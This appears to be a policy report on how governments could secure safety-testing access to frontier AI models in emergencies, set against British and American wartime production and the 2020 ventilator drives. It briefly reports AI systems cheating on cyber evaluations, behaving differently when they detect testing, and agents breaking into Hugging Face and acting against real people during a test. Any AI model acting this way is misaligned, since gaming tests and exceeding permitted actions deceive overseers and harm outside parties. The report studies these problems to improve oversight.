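# Securing safety-testing capacity from AI developers in an emergency: voluntary agreements and compulsory powers

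## What is safety-testing capacity, and why would a government need it quickly?

Safety-testing capacity is the model access, skilled people, computing power, tools and information that testers need to find out what dangerous things an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and test them for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments also test them, in Britain through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and in the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access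 to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported.

Both bodies rely mainly on the developers' consent, and the developers largely decide what the testers see and for how long. A late or partial test may do little harm in ordinary times, but in an emergency a government might need more access, and sooner. It could seek that access through voluntary agreements or require it by law. How well either would work depends a good deal on what a test involves.

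### One test, step by step

A government may want to know, before a new model goes on sale, whether it could help an attacker break into the computers that run a power grid. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how the institute's testers would approach a question like this.

Testers first have to work out how a model's ability could lead to real-world harm, including who the attacker is, how skilled they are, and which step currently holds them back. If the concern is a novice attacker, the test questions should be worded as a novice would word them. UK AISI also aims to decide in advance which scores would count as crossing a threshold, so that nobody changes the threshold after seeing the results.

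Testers next build tasks. They can't have a model attack a real power grid, so they use stand-ins, and experts have to judge whether these are good ones. A common form is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden inside a target computer system. Testers need to cover a range of cyber tasks, because UK AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly from one kind to another. They may also use written questions, have experts probe the model by hand, or run a study comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search. All this takes time, so UK AISI designs and approves its experiments and drafts the report before it receives the model.

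Testers also need access to the model itself, and the public version is not enough. Its developer has trained it to refuse many harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. Safeguards-off access means using a version whose refusals and filters the developer has reduced or removed. This can be a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse, or the normal model with its classifiers switched off. Without this access, it is hard to tell whether a model is unable to do something or its safeguards are preventing it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) that US developers frequently supply CAISI with such versions.

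The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers reword instructions, change settings and wrap the model in software that lets it act, read the result and try again. They may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on related examples. If testers refine these methods on the same tasks they use for the reported score, that score will be too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and holding back the rest until the final run. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing power also changes the capability that a test measures.

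Scoring requires human judgement. Models give varying answers, so testers run each task several times. Software can check whether a model captured the flag in a hacking exercise. Another language model often marks open-ended answers, and people check a sample of its marks. Testers also have to read the transcripts, because a model may fail if it misread the instructions or if the provider served a degraded copy, and it may succeed by cheating. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

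Finally, the testers judge the risk. They compare the scores with the thresholds and with what human experts or older models can do, then return to the path they traced at the start. A high score on hidden flags does not by itself mean that the grid is in danger. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

Even a prepared team needs a minimum amount of time to complete the whole sequence. UK AISI's lightest tier of testing is automatic and takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Its deepest tier, in which experts probe by hand, can take several weeks. Developers have often given evaluators less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose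 AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they lack time to design new methods or repeat failed runs.

### Who holds the five parts

Only the developer can grant access to a closed model, because its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on the developer's servers. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some fine-tuning, and white-box access opens the internals fully. Testers with deeper access have found dangerous capabilities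 that questioning alone missed.

Developers, outside evaluators and governments all have skilled people, but those people know different things. The developer's engineers know the model and which techniques bring out its best performance. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, have their own methods and experience with several companies' models. Governments employ testers as well as people with secret knowledge of weapons and hostile states, whom a company could not easily hire.

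A government can rent only some of the computing power it needs for testing. It can host its simulated networks on rented computers, but a closed model runs on machines that the developer controls, and limits on the rate of queries can leave a tester with too few runs for a reliable result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that outside evaluators also often lack the money for large runs.

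Tools are the easiest part to share. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and many task sets are public. Governments, evaluators and developers also each keep some private task sets, which are more useful because a model cannot have been trained on them. But fine-tuning a closed model requires an interface that only its developer can provide access to.

The developer and the government each have information that the other lacks. The developer knows what went into the training data, what its own tests found and how the safeguards work, while the government knows about threats. An outside evaluator may have neither kind of information. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

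A government can build up people, tools and some computing power over years, but only the developer can provide access to a closed model or knowledge of how it was made. Developers have serious reasons for withholding these. A model with its safeguards off would be useful to criminals, and Hurel and colleagues list model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure among the dangers of letting outsiders in. They also find that developers restrict access out of security concerns, while evaluators lack information they need.

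### Three emergencies

The mildest case is a dangerous capability discovered shortly before release. This has already happened. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that further evaluations had led it to classify its Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. By OpenAI's definition, such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every stage. A government that learned of such a finding would want the safeguards-off version, the developer's own results and the engineers who produced them within a day or two. It would then need time to confirm the finding and test the proposed safeguards, which would take one to several weeks on UK AISI's figures. Because the developer controls the release date, this is the one emergency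 in which a government can gain testing time directly by asking for a delay.

An incident already under way leaves no time for such a delay. A model might be helping criminals, or acting outside its instructions, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Testers would need to find out which model was responsible and under what settings, whether other models do the same, and whether the fix works. The developer would have to supply logs, an exact copy of the version and configuration involved, and staff who can answer questions immediately. Some of this is needed within hours. When UK AISI discovered in 2026 that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations, it contained the incident in about an hour, when its full investigation had only begun.

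In the third emergency, somebody steals or leaks the model. A thief with the weights can leave out the classifiers and train the refusals away, so earlier tests of the product with its safeguards on would be of little use. The government needs to know the most that a capable adversary could get out of the model, and which hospitals, banks or networks to protect first. It would ask exactly what was taken, and would want access to an identical copy with the safeguards off, the ability to fine-tune it, and a lot of computing power. A rough answer in days would be more useful than a good one in two months, but deeper testing would have to continue for weeks because nobody can recall a stolen file. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) include a similar theft among the scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, and warn that it could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond. They recommend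 setting up response plans, drills and auditors inside the companies beforehand.

### From request to requisition

The table lists ways a government can get what it needs in these cases, roughly from the gentlest to the most forceful. A law may combine several of them.

| Instrument | What the government does | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks; the developer may decline | Any of the five parts, if the developer is willing |
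| Agreement | Settles terms for testing in advance | Any of the five parts, within those terms |
| Paid contract | Buys access, computing power or staff time | Whatever the developer agrees to sell |
| Priority order | Puts its own order ahead of other customers' | Goods and services that the law covers |
| Information demand | Requires records, results or answers | Information |
| Statutory testing duty | Requires the developer to test, or to admit testers | Access and the developer's own testing work |
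| Requisition | Takes over property, usually for compensation | Computers and perhaps model weights |

The table's rows from the priority order down describe compulsory powers, meaning legal authority to order a company to act, give access or hand over information, with a penalty for refusal. A more forceful power does not always secure more testing capacity. Requisition could give a government the weights and the machines but not the engineers' knowledge, and without the engineers' help, government testers might spend the first days learning how to run the model.

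Legal demands for information have not always been quick or detailed. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) compared the legal duties of the time with voluntary promises. The European Union's AI Act gave developers up to two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model had reached the level of "high-impact capabilities". A proposed US rule, under an executive order that President Trump has since revoked, would have required developers to report test results every quarter. Neither timetable would have suited an incident measured in hours. The companies' own safety policies promised considerably more detail about capabilities than either legal regime required, though this may be due more to how new those regimes were than to their being compulsory.

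### Why a test is harder to order than goods

Poor safety testing is harder for a government to detect than poor steel plate. A government that orders plate can measure it and send a sample to a laboratory, so it has a fair chance of finding out if the plate is substandard. But suppose it orders a developer to test a model, and the developer reports that the model solved none of the thirty hacking tasks. The model may be unable to hack, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, set a low cap on computing power, or left the safeguards on. The report would look much the same in each case, and every statement in it could be true.

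A model's successes in safety tests are easier to check than its failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do. A buyer can check a success by reading the transcript and making sure the model did not cheat. A failure sets no upper bound, and the only good way to check it is to repeat much of the work, which takes the same access, people and time whose shortage prompted the order.

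A developer also has a commercial reason to prefer a test that finds nothing. That doesn't mean it will cheat; OpenAI announced the Astra finding itself. But an order can make a developer run a test without ensuring that it tries hard to find problems, and a court would struggle to say how much effort was enough. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

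A government can fix some of this by demanding the full logs, the computing budget and a record of every setting that the developer's testers tried and dropped, and having its own experts look for signs of a half-hearted job. It can also order access instead of results and do the testing itself. That is closer to buying goods, since its own testers can check for a degraded copy by comparing the model's scores with the developer's published ones. They would still depend on the developer for the helpful-only version, for which there may be no published scores, and for advice on how to get the best performance from it.

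## What did wartime governments learn about asking industry and ordering it?

Wartime governments had an easier job than a government that wants safety tests, because they mostly wanted things they could count. Even so, neither a company's promise nor a legal order achieved much on its own. In four emergencies between 1915 and 1953, British and American officials asked, paid, threatened and ordered, often all within a year, so working out which of these raised production takes some care.

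### Britain's shells, 1915

By the spring of 1915 the British army in France was short of artillery shells. Its planners had relied heavily on shrapnel and had not foreseen how quickly trench warfare would use up high explosive. When an attack at Aubers Ridge failed in May, The Times blamed the shortage, and the scandal helped push the Liberal government into a coalition. The War Office had ordered mostly from a short list of established arms firms, which had accepted more orders than they could fill. Many of their skilled workers had joined the army.

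The government first asked the unions to cooperate. An early draft of a defence bill would have banned strikes in munitions works and imposed arbitration, but David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, preferred an agreement and called union leaders to the Treasury in March. They agreed to give up strikes during the war and to accept "dilution", which meant splitting skilled jobs into simpler ones for women and less-skilled men. But the leaders could not get their members to comply, because the members saw employers' profits rising and feared for their trades, and dilution made little progress.

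In July the Munitions of War Act made the bargain compulsory. It banned strikes in munitions work, stopped workers from leaving a munitions job without their employer's consent, and limited profits in "controlled" factories to a fifth above their pre-war level. Lloyd George took charge of a new Ministry of Munitions, which brought in firms that had never made shells. By the end of the war, the ministry had also opened more than 200 factories of its own. Britain made about half a million shells in 1914, 6 million in 1915, 46 million in 1916 and 76 million in 1917.

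The Act was only partly responsible for the rise in shell output. Most of the shells delivered in 1915 came from orders the War Office had placed before the ministry existed, and later growth depended heavily on the new factories. The ban on strikes failed its first big test within a fortnight, when about 200,000 South Wales coal miners stopped work. The courts could not fine or jail them all, and Lloyd George settled within a week, largely on the miners' terms.

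Quality also suffered. By common estimates, up to 30 per cent of British shells fired on the Somme in 1916 failed to explode, partly because inexperienced firms were making fuses in a hurry.

### The War Industries Board, 1917–18

The United States entered the war in April 1917 and set up the War Industries Board in July, after an earlier General Munitions Board had proved too weak to coordinate army and navy purchases. The new board had little legal power of its own. In March 1918 President Wilson put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge and gave him a wider remit to decide whose orders came first. Baruch could also count on the president's powers under the National Defense Act of 1916 to place compulsory orders and take over the plants of companies that refused them.

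Officials used these powers mostly as a threat. In September 1917 the steel companies agreed to sell plate at 3.25 cents a pound, when the market price was about 11 cents. The lower price still left the big producers a good profit, and refusing it would have risked a takeover. Baruch later described a 1918 meeting where car makers refused to cut civilian production. While they listened, he telephoned the officials in charge of railways and fuel and arranged to stop the manufacturers' freight cars and coal. The car makers then agreed to a cut. Baruch told the story to his own advantage, but it fits the way the board worked, because cutting off a company's supplies was usually easier than running its factory.

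Bargaining failed with the railways. Five railway executives formed a voluntary board in April 1917 to run the country's lines as one system. Traffic jammed anyway, in part because officials labelled so much freight "priority" that the label became meaningless. Wilson took over the railways in December, guaranteed their owners an income, and left most of the managers in place. The government handed the lines back in 1920.

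By a common estimate, US industrial production rose about 20 per cent under the War Industries Board, but most of the weapons arrived too late. The American army used some 2,250 artillery pieces at the front, of which only a little over 100 were American-made. In *Industrial Mobilization*, the historian Alan Gropman attributes much of this to poor organisation, and writes that Congress thought the mobilisation so inept that it passed a law in 1920 requiring the War Department to plan for the next one. Baruch got some quick decisions on price and supply by bargaining with powers in reserve, but this could not make up for the months in which nobody had placed orders or built plants.

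### Converting the car industry, 1940–42

In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. American firms had built only about 30,000 between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Roosevelt brought William Knudsen, who had run General Motors, to Washington to organise production. But Knudsen's commission could only advise and persuade, and Gropman notes that nobody told it which kinds of aircraft to order.

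Car makers had the workers and machinery the arms programme needed, but their sales were the best in years. They accepted military work, preferring to do it in new plants, and kept making cars. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, proposed using the industry's idle capacity to build 500 fighter planes a day. His union wanted a say in running the scheme, and Socialist Project's *System Change, Class War, and the WW2 Economic Conversion Experience* (2022), a left-wing history, argues that plans of this kind threatened managers' control as well as sales. Manufacturers objected that aircraft needed finer tolerances and different tools. After Pearl Harbor the unions claimed that for a year they had wanted all-out conversion, but *Debate; Reuther Plan*, an article in Wayne State University's archive, points out that the original plan had covered only idle capacity.

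The government tried an agreement in the spring of 1941, when Knudsen persuaded every car company to cut its output for the 1942 model year by about a fifth. Time magazine calculated that this would release 70,000 skilled workers and 1.38 million tons of steel. In July Leon Henderson, the official responsible for prices and civilian supply, tried to order a further cut. Knudsen's new agency, the Office of Production Management, disputed Henderson's authority, and in August Roosevelt moved responsibility for civilian supply from Henderson to Knudsen's office. Gropman observes that the office was staffed by industrialists who wanted to produce for the civilian market. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors together made $430.6 million in the first nine months of 1941, against $296.1 million in 1939, according to Senate committee figures reported by the Trotskyist writer Glotzer (1942).

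The government moved from persuasion to orders a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It banned sales of new cars on 2 January 1942, according to the Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942). Two days later, Henderson ordered Detroit to stop making civilian cars and trucks from 1 February, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*. The last cars came off the lines later in February, and the government kept about 520,000 to ration. New-car sales had averaged 3.3 million a year from 1935 to 1941. In 1943 dealers sold 139, according to *U.S. Economic Productivity 1941-1944*, a student paper from San Jose State University.

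Stopping car production was much quicker than starting arms production. About 200 executives, union leaders and officials met in January 1942 to plan the conversion, but *Time* reported that "little was accomplished". That month the Truman Committee, a Senate committee that the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* describes as deliberately bipartisan, criticised the Office of Production Management and the car and aircraft industries, and Roosevelt replaced the office with a War Production Board under Donald Nelson. *Victory* (1942), a government bulletin, reported that Nelson thought the year's targets of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks could be met only if many civilian plants converted, and that he gave himself six months to convert them. The Truman Committee's report to the U.S. Senate (1942) also examined charges about "dollar-a-year men", executives whom companies lent to the government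 while still paying their salaries. The government needed people who understood these industries, most of whom worked in them.

In January 1942, General Motors grouped five plants that had stopped making cars and car parts into an aircraft division. Using a proven design from another manufacturer, Grumman, the plants produced their first fighter in September. Reuther was right that car plants could help build aircraft, and the manufacturers were right that it would take a lot of retooling. The economist Alexander Field calculates that only one in twelve of the 300,000 aircraft the United States built between 1940 and 1945 was finished by the time of Pearl Harbor. Field (2025) writes in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that "barely five percent" of the period's real defence spending had taken place by then.

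The move from asking in 1941 to ordering in 1942 was only one reason car makers converted. The war had also cut off the industry's rubber, so they would soon have had little to sell. Executives had feared losing civilian customers if they converted, according to an EBSCO reference article. A ban that applied to every maker at once removed much of the risk that a rival would take those customers, which a request to one company could not do. An AI developer that the government asked to delay a release would have a similar worry.

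### Korea and the steel mills, 1950–53

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, after many wartime powers had lapsed. President Truman asked Congress for new ones in July and signed the Defense Production Act on 8 September. The Act let the president put military orders ahead of others, allocate materials, requisition property, lend money for new plants and control wages and prices. It also gave companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperated at the government's request. Congress let the requisition power and the wage and price controls lapse in 1953, but the priority and lending powers survived and remain the basis of the Act today.

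The US government wanted more weapons and a larger industrial base in case the Korean War spread. Most companies cooperated, on favorable terms. Congress revived the fast tax write-offs of the Second World War, and steel companies used them heavily. American steel capacity rose from about 99 million tons a year at the start of 1950 to about 124 million at the start of 1954.

The worst interruption came from a pay dispute. In March 1952 a government board recommended a wage rise for steelworkers. The companies refused to grant it without a bigger price rise than officials would allow, and the union called a strike for 9 April. The evening before, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running them for the government. Youngstown Sheet and Tube and other firms sued.

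The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman's seizure. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the administration did not claim to have met them. It had told the court that the requisition procedure was too slow and cumbersome. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

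Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote the opinion that lawyers now cite most. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against Congress's wishes. He put the steel seizure in that last category. Under the decision, declaring an emergency would not by itself entitle a president to take over an AI developer's computers or model weights. Government lawyers would have to find a law that covered them, though Congress can still authorise seizures.

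The seizure kept the mills open for some weeks but did not settle the dispute. After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days, until the companies got a larger price rise and the workers a better contract. US steel output fell from about 105 million tons in 1951 to 93 million in 1952, then rose to nearly 112 million in 1953.

### Five tools that are easy to confuse

In all four episodes governments used several tools at once, and people sometimes call the mixture "mobilization" or "ordering industry". The tools solve different problems, and the best figures for telling them apart come from the 1940s.

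Many wartime contracts repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee, which removed most of the risk of working on an unfamiliar product. But a contract alone may not persuade a company to build a factory it will not need in peacetime. In 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government bank, offered to lend the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright the whole cost of an engine plant at 3 per cent interest. The company would repay the loan only out of its engine sales and would keep the plant after the war, but it refused. American Affairs explains that military orders might have ended long before the plant had paid for itself, and that the repayments would have counted towards the company's capped profits.

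When the government finances a plant, it takes that risk itself. A subsidiary of the same bank, the Defense Plant Corporation, paid for factories, kept ownership, and leased them to companies that knew how to run them. By the end of the war it had financed more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion. These produced 96 per cent of the country's synthetic rubber and 71 per cent of its aircraft and engines.

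The corporation often approved projects within a day when it used standard terms, but it was slow when the bank's chairman, Jesse Jones, insisted on bargaining in person. Aluminium was the worst case. Planners' only source of technical information was Alcoa, the sole American producer of the raw metal, which assured them it could meet the need. They later found they were 600 million pounds short. Jones then took over a deal his staff had nearly completed with a new competitor, Reynolds Metals, and negotiated one with Alcoa that a Senate report found far too favourable to the company. American Affairs blames Jones's delays for the fact that less than a tenth of the new capacity was ready at the time of Pearl Harbor. A government that wanted AI tests would be in much the same position as those planners if the developer were its only source on what a model could do.

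Tax write-offs leave the investment to the company but make it cheaper. From October 1940 a company could write off an approved defence plant over five years, instead of at the usual rate for a building of 5 per cent a year. Companies used the scheme for about $6.5 billion of investment, roughly a quarter of the manufacturing total. Most projects were small, and disputes among officials delayed approvals. Companies also still bore the risk that worried them most, that demand would end with the war.

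In March 1941 the Office of Production Management used a priority order to make aluminium producers serve defence customers first, and similar rules followed for copper, steel, rubber and other materials. These orders put existing capacity to use quickly but added no new capacity. Because every agency wanted everything at once, priorities lost their value, much as they had on the railways in 1917. Officials eventually found it more efficient to allocate fixed quantities of material to each use, as Gropman describes.

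During the Second World War, officials seized companies mainly over labour disputes. They took over some to break strikes, others for defying rules that protected unions, and a few for poor performance, according to Duncan's (2017) review of *Destructive Creation*. As with the steel mills in 1952, the existing managers usually stayed on. Seizure could reopen a plant whose managers and workers knew their jobs, but it did not give officials any skill the company lacked.

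### What the historians dispute

Historians still disagree about who deserves the credit for American war production. In *Freedom's Forge* (2012), Arthur Herman gives most of it to business. Kirkus Reviews' *Freedom's Forge* summarises his account as one in which the weapons came from "the voluntary cooperation of businesses", to the dismay of officials who had hoped to bring business under government control. Herman admires Knudsen for letting the companies best able to make a product volunteer for the contract, an approach he describes in Chief Executive's *How American Business Saved Civilization*. He argues that it brought in whole networks of subcontractors that no official in Washington could have organised.

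He is right that companies had the know-how. Every government in these episodes, even those that had taken over plants, depended on private managers. His case is weaker on initiative. Curtiss-Wright turned down a very generous loan, and the car makers kept producing cars in 1941. The head of Bethlehem Steel said he could not justify spending "our stockholders' money" on plants with no commercial value. These were reasonable business decisions, and the companies changed them when the government took on the risk or, in the car makers' case, banned car production.

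Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) argues that public money and direction were central to wartime production. He calls business and government "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners", and argues that companies later used public relations to play down the government's part. Jaworski (2017), in a review of the book, finds this convincing and highlights the inspectors and auditors whom the government stationed in plants to check goods before delivery. Duncan is more doubtful, pointing out that large companies still won most of the main contracts and that some found ways around the wartime tax on excess profits.

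Wilson has the stronger argument about financing, though. According to American Affairs, the Defense Plant Corporation alone financed about two-thirds of the industrial capacity that private companies added around and during the war. The magazine favours a new state industrial bank, so it has a reason to praise the old one, but the economist Robert Gordon reached a compatible conclusion from the national accounts. He argued that government-owned, company-run plants help explain how private industry produced so much with so little measured investment of its own, according to an article from the Independent Institute, a free-market research group. Britain's national factories fit the same pattern. The War Industries Board fits it less well, since it relied more on price bargaining and produced fewer weapons in time for use in the war, although it also had a much shorter period to work in.

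In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) disputes the belief that war production made industry more efficient. He calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output for a given combination of labour and capital, grew by 3.05 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.4 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948. From 1941 to 1945, it fell by 5.1 per cent a year. Workers did get faster at building a particular bomber, but the factory then had to retool for the next one, and most of what they had learned was of little use after the war.

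The wartime figures depend on awkward judgements, such as how much of the price difference between a B-29 bomber and the older B-24, which cost about a third as much, reflected a better aircraft and how much was inflation. Field prefers to compare 1941 with 1948 because production in both years was mostly civilian, though he acknowledges that Gordon remains unpersuaded. His case is consistent with the rise in output, because the United States made over 96,000 aircraft in 1944 by using far more labour and machinery, however inefficiently. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, takes some encouragement from this, since a country can repeat hard work and heavy spending more easily than a miracle. It is less encouraging for a government in a hurry, because American mobilization didn't peak until November 1943, nearly two years after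 Pearl Harbor.

Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never back to where it would otherwise have been. Governments did dismantle much of what they had set up in these episodes. Britain repealed the Munitions of War Act in 1919, the War Industries Board closed within two months of the armistice, and the US government sold or gave up most of its war plants after 1945. Some legal powers lasted longer. Roosevelt could set up Knudsen's commission in 1940 without asking Congress because the 1916 law that allowed it was still in force. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 with its main powers due to end within two years, and has since renewed it more than 50 times.

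## How did the United States and Britain obtain ventilators in 2020?

In March 2020 the American and British governments both feared that covid-19 would leave them short of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who can't. Britain appealed to its manufacturers and paid the ones it chose to work with. The United States was already negotiating with manufacturers when, on 27 March, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors (GM) to make ventilators.

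### General Motors and Ventec

GM built another company's design, as it had with the Grumman fighter in 1942. The design was a portable ventilator that could support intensive-care patients, made by Ventec Life Systems, a small firm near Seattle. The two companies first spoke on 17 March. According to General Motors (2020), a GM team flew to Seattle two days later, and by 23 March GM had a plan for obtaining every part. On 25 March crews began preparing a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

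They did this without a government contract. Ventec was handling the talks with Washington, and its chief strategy officer, Chris Brooks, complained that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had asked several times that week for estimates of numbers and prices without settling on any (Krisher, 2020, *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators*). Brooks warned that this could slow production because Ventec didn't know how many machines to build.

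On 27 March, Ventec and GM announced in *Ventec Life Systems and GM Partner to Mass Produce Critical Care Ventilators* (2020) that they could deliver the first machines in April and work up to more than 10,000 a month. The same day, Trump complained on Twitter that GM had promised 40,000 ventilators quickly but was now offering only 6,000 in late April, and that it wanted too much money. He then signed the *Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020), which told the health secretary to use "any and all authority" under the Act to make GM accept and prioritise ventilator contracts. The order left the number of machines to the secretary and set no price or delivery date. In his *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* (2020), Trump called the negotiations productive but added that "GM was wasting time".

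The health department awarded General Motors (GM) the contract on 8 April. GM was to supply 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million, with 6,132 due by 1 June and the rest by the end of August, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020). It was a rated contract, so GM had to put it ahead of other orders, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government* (2020) explained. GM began mass production on 14 April, expected to ship just over 600 ventilators that month, and delivered the last of the 30,000 on 31 August.

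### Did the order speed up production?

The order came ten days after the companies' first call and two days after work began at Kokomo. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Orders GM to Make Ventilators Under Defense Production Law* (2020) reported that GM was by then "within weeks of starting production". The delay Brooks described arose because FEMA had not decided how many ventilators it wanted, and Trump's memorandum did not specify a number. Trump had attacked an offer of only 6,000 ventilators in late April, but the contract gave GM until June to deliver about that many.

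Trump argued that the normal "give-and-take" of contracting would take too long. The timeline gives this some support, since the talks had dragged on for days and the department awarded the contract 12 days after the order. The threat may also have helped lower the price, which came to about $16,300 a machine. Brooks had put the usual cost at about $18,000, and the trade magazine EV Design & Manufacturing noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs had paid a distributor $16,800 for the same device a year earlier. But GM had already said it was working at cost.

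The priority rating could have helped GM get parts when ventilator makers around the world were competing for them. But a government can also put a rating on a contract that a company signs willingly, so this advantage did not require forcing GM to act.

Ford is a rough comparison for General Motors because Trump's order of 27 March did not cover it, though he urged it on Twitter to move faster. Ford worked with General Electric to make 50,000 ventilators under a $336 million contract. HealthDay's *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020) reported on 2 September that both car makers had finished. Ford's result is weak evidence against the order, because the government gave the General Electric contract a priority rating too, and the much lower price per machine suggests a simpler design.

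The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that much was unknown about how well the Defense Production Act had worked. Its 2020 report, *Defense Production Act*, counted nine priority-rated ventilator contracts, initially for about 181,000 machines at $2.3 billion. A health department official said that most of the machines had arrived by the end of September, but the department did not give GAO detailed delivery figures. GAO could not verify all the award dates, and its list puts the GM contract at 4 May and $476.1 million. It also found that the federal purchasing database identified the priority rating on only four of 25 rated medical contracts.

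Officials also had little practice with the Act. A 2019 exercise had shown that agencies were unsure how to use it in a pandemic, but the health department had not acted on its recommendations before the pandemic began. Only three of the department's 20 contracting officers had experience placing priority ratings. FEMA did not set up its voluntary agreement with medical suppliers, which gave them some antitrust protection, until August.

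The order probably saved some days of bargaining. It probably did not bring forward the first machines, because GM had started converting the factory that made them before Trump signed it.

### Britain's Ventilator Challenge

At the beginning of March, health officials in England estimated that in a reasonable worst case they might need 90,000 beds with ventilators. Hospitals reported having about 7,400 ventilators, including some from ambulances and children's wards. The government responded with two programmes, described in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). The health department bought ventilators from existing suppliers and on the world market. From 13 March, the Cabinet Office ran the Ventilator Challenge, an appeal to British industry to build more.

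The Cabinet Office first asked for 30,000 machines in two weeks. Officials later told ministers that they had never thought this achievable and had meant it to "wake up the industry". Boris Johnson, the prime minister, appealed to manufacturers himself in a call on 16 March, and more than 5,000 offers of help came in. A panel of doctors, regulators and officials narrowed these down, and the Cabinet Office gave financial support to 17 participants.

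The Cabinet Office agreed to cover participants' reasonable costs for design, parts and factory space before it knew which designs worked, much as the Defense Plant Corporation had paid for new plants in the 1940s. It also agreed to cover the two largest manufacturing groups, without limit, against claims over patents, competition law and some product failures. Its biggest contract allowed a 15 per cent mark-up on direct costs, compared with the usual 8 to 10 per cent on low-risk defence contracts. Companies were free to refuse, but these terms removed most of the financial reasons for doing so.

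The British government eventually bought ventilators from three participants. The largest order went to Penlon, a specialist firm that normally made 40 to 50 machines a month. Ford, Airbus, Siemens, McLaren and others helped Penlon build about 11,700 ventilators, using a design adapted from Penlon's anaesthesia machine. The Cabinet Office placed the first order on 26 March, the first machines shipped on 13 April, and production ended in early July. Rolls-Royce and GKN Aerospace helped Smiths Medical make about 1,500 of its existing transport ventilators, and Breas Medical supplied 2,000 ventilators across two models it had recently launched.

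No mechanical ventilator designed from scratch got as far as a production order. The British government dropped designs from Dyson and the consultancy TTP, from Oxford University and King's College London, and from a group that included Formula One engineers. The only new design to succeed was a simpler breathing aid from University College London and Mercedes, which the health department took over and ordered separately.

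The machines arrived too late for the first peak. By the week of 13 April, the challenge had produced about 200 ventilators, and the health department's purchases had added about 400. At the end of April the government had about 11,500 ventilators in total, short of its target of 18,000. The challenge had supplied 12,300 by the end of June and 15,100 by 3 August, around the time the government's total passed 30,000.

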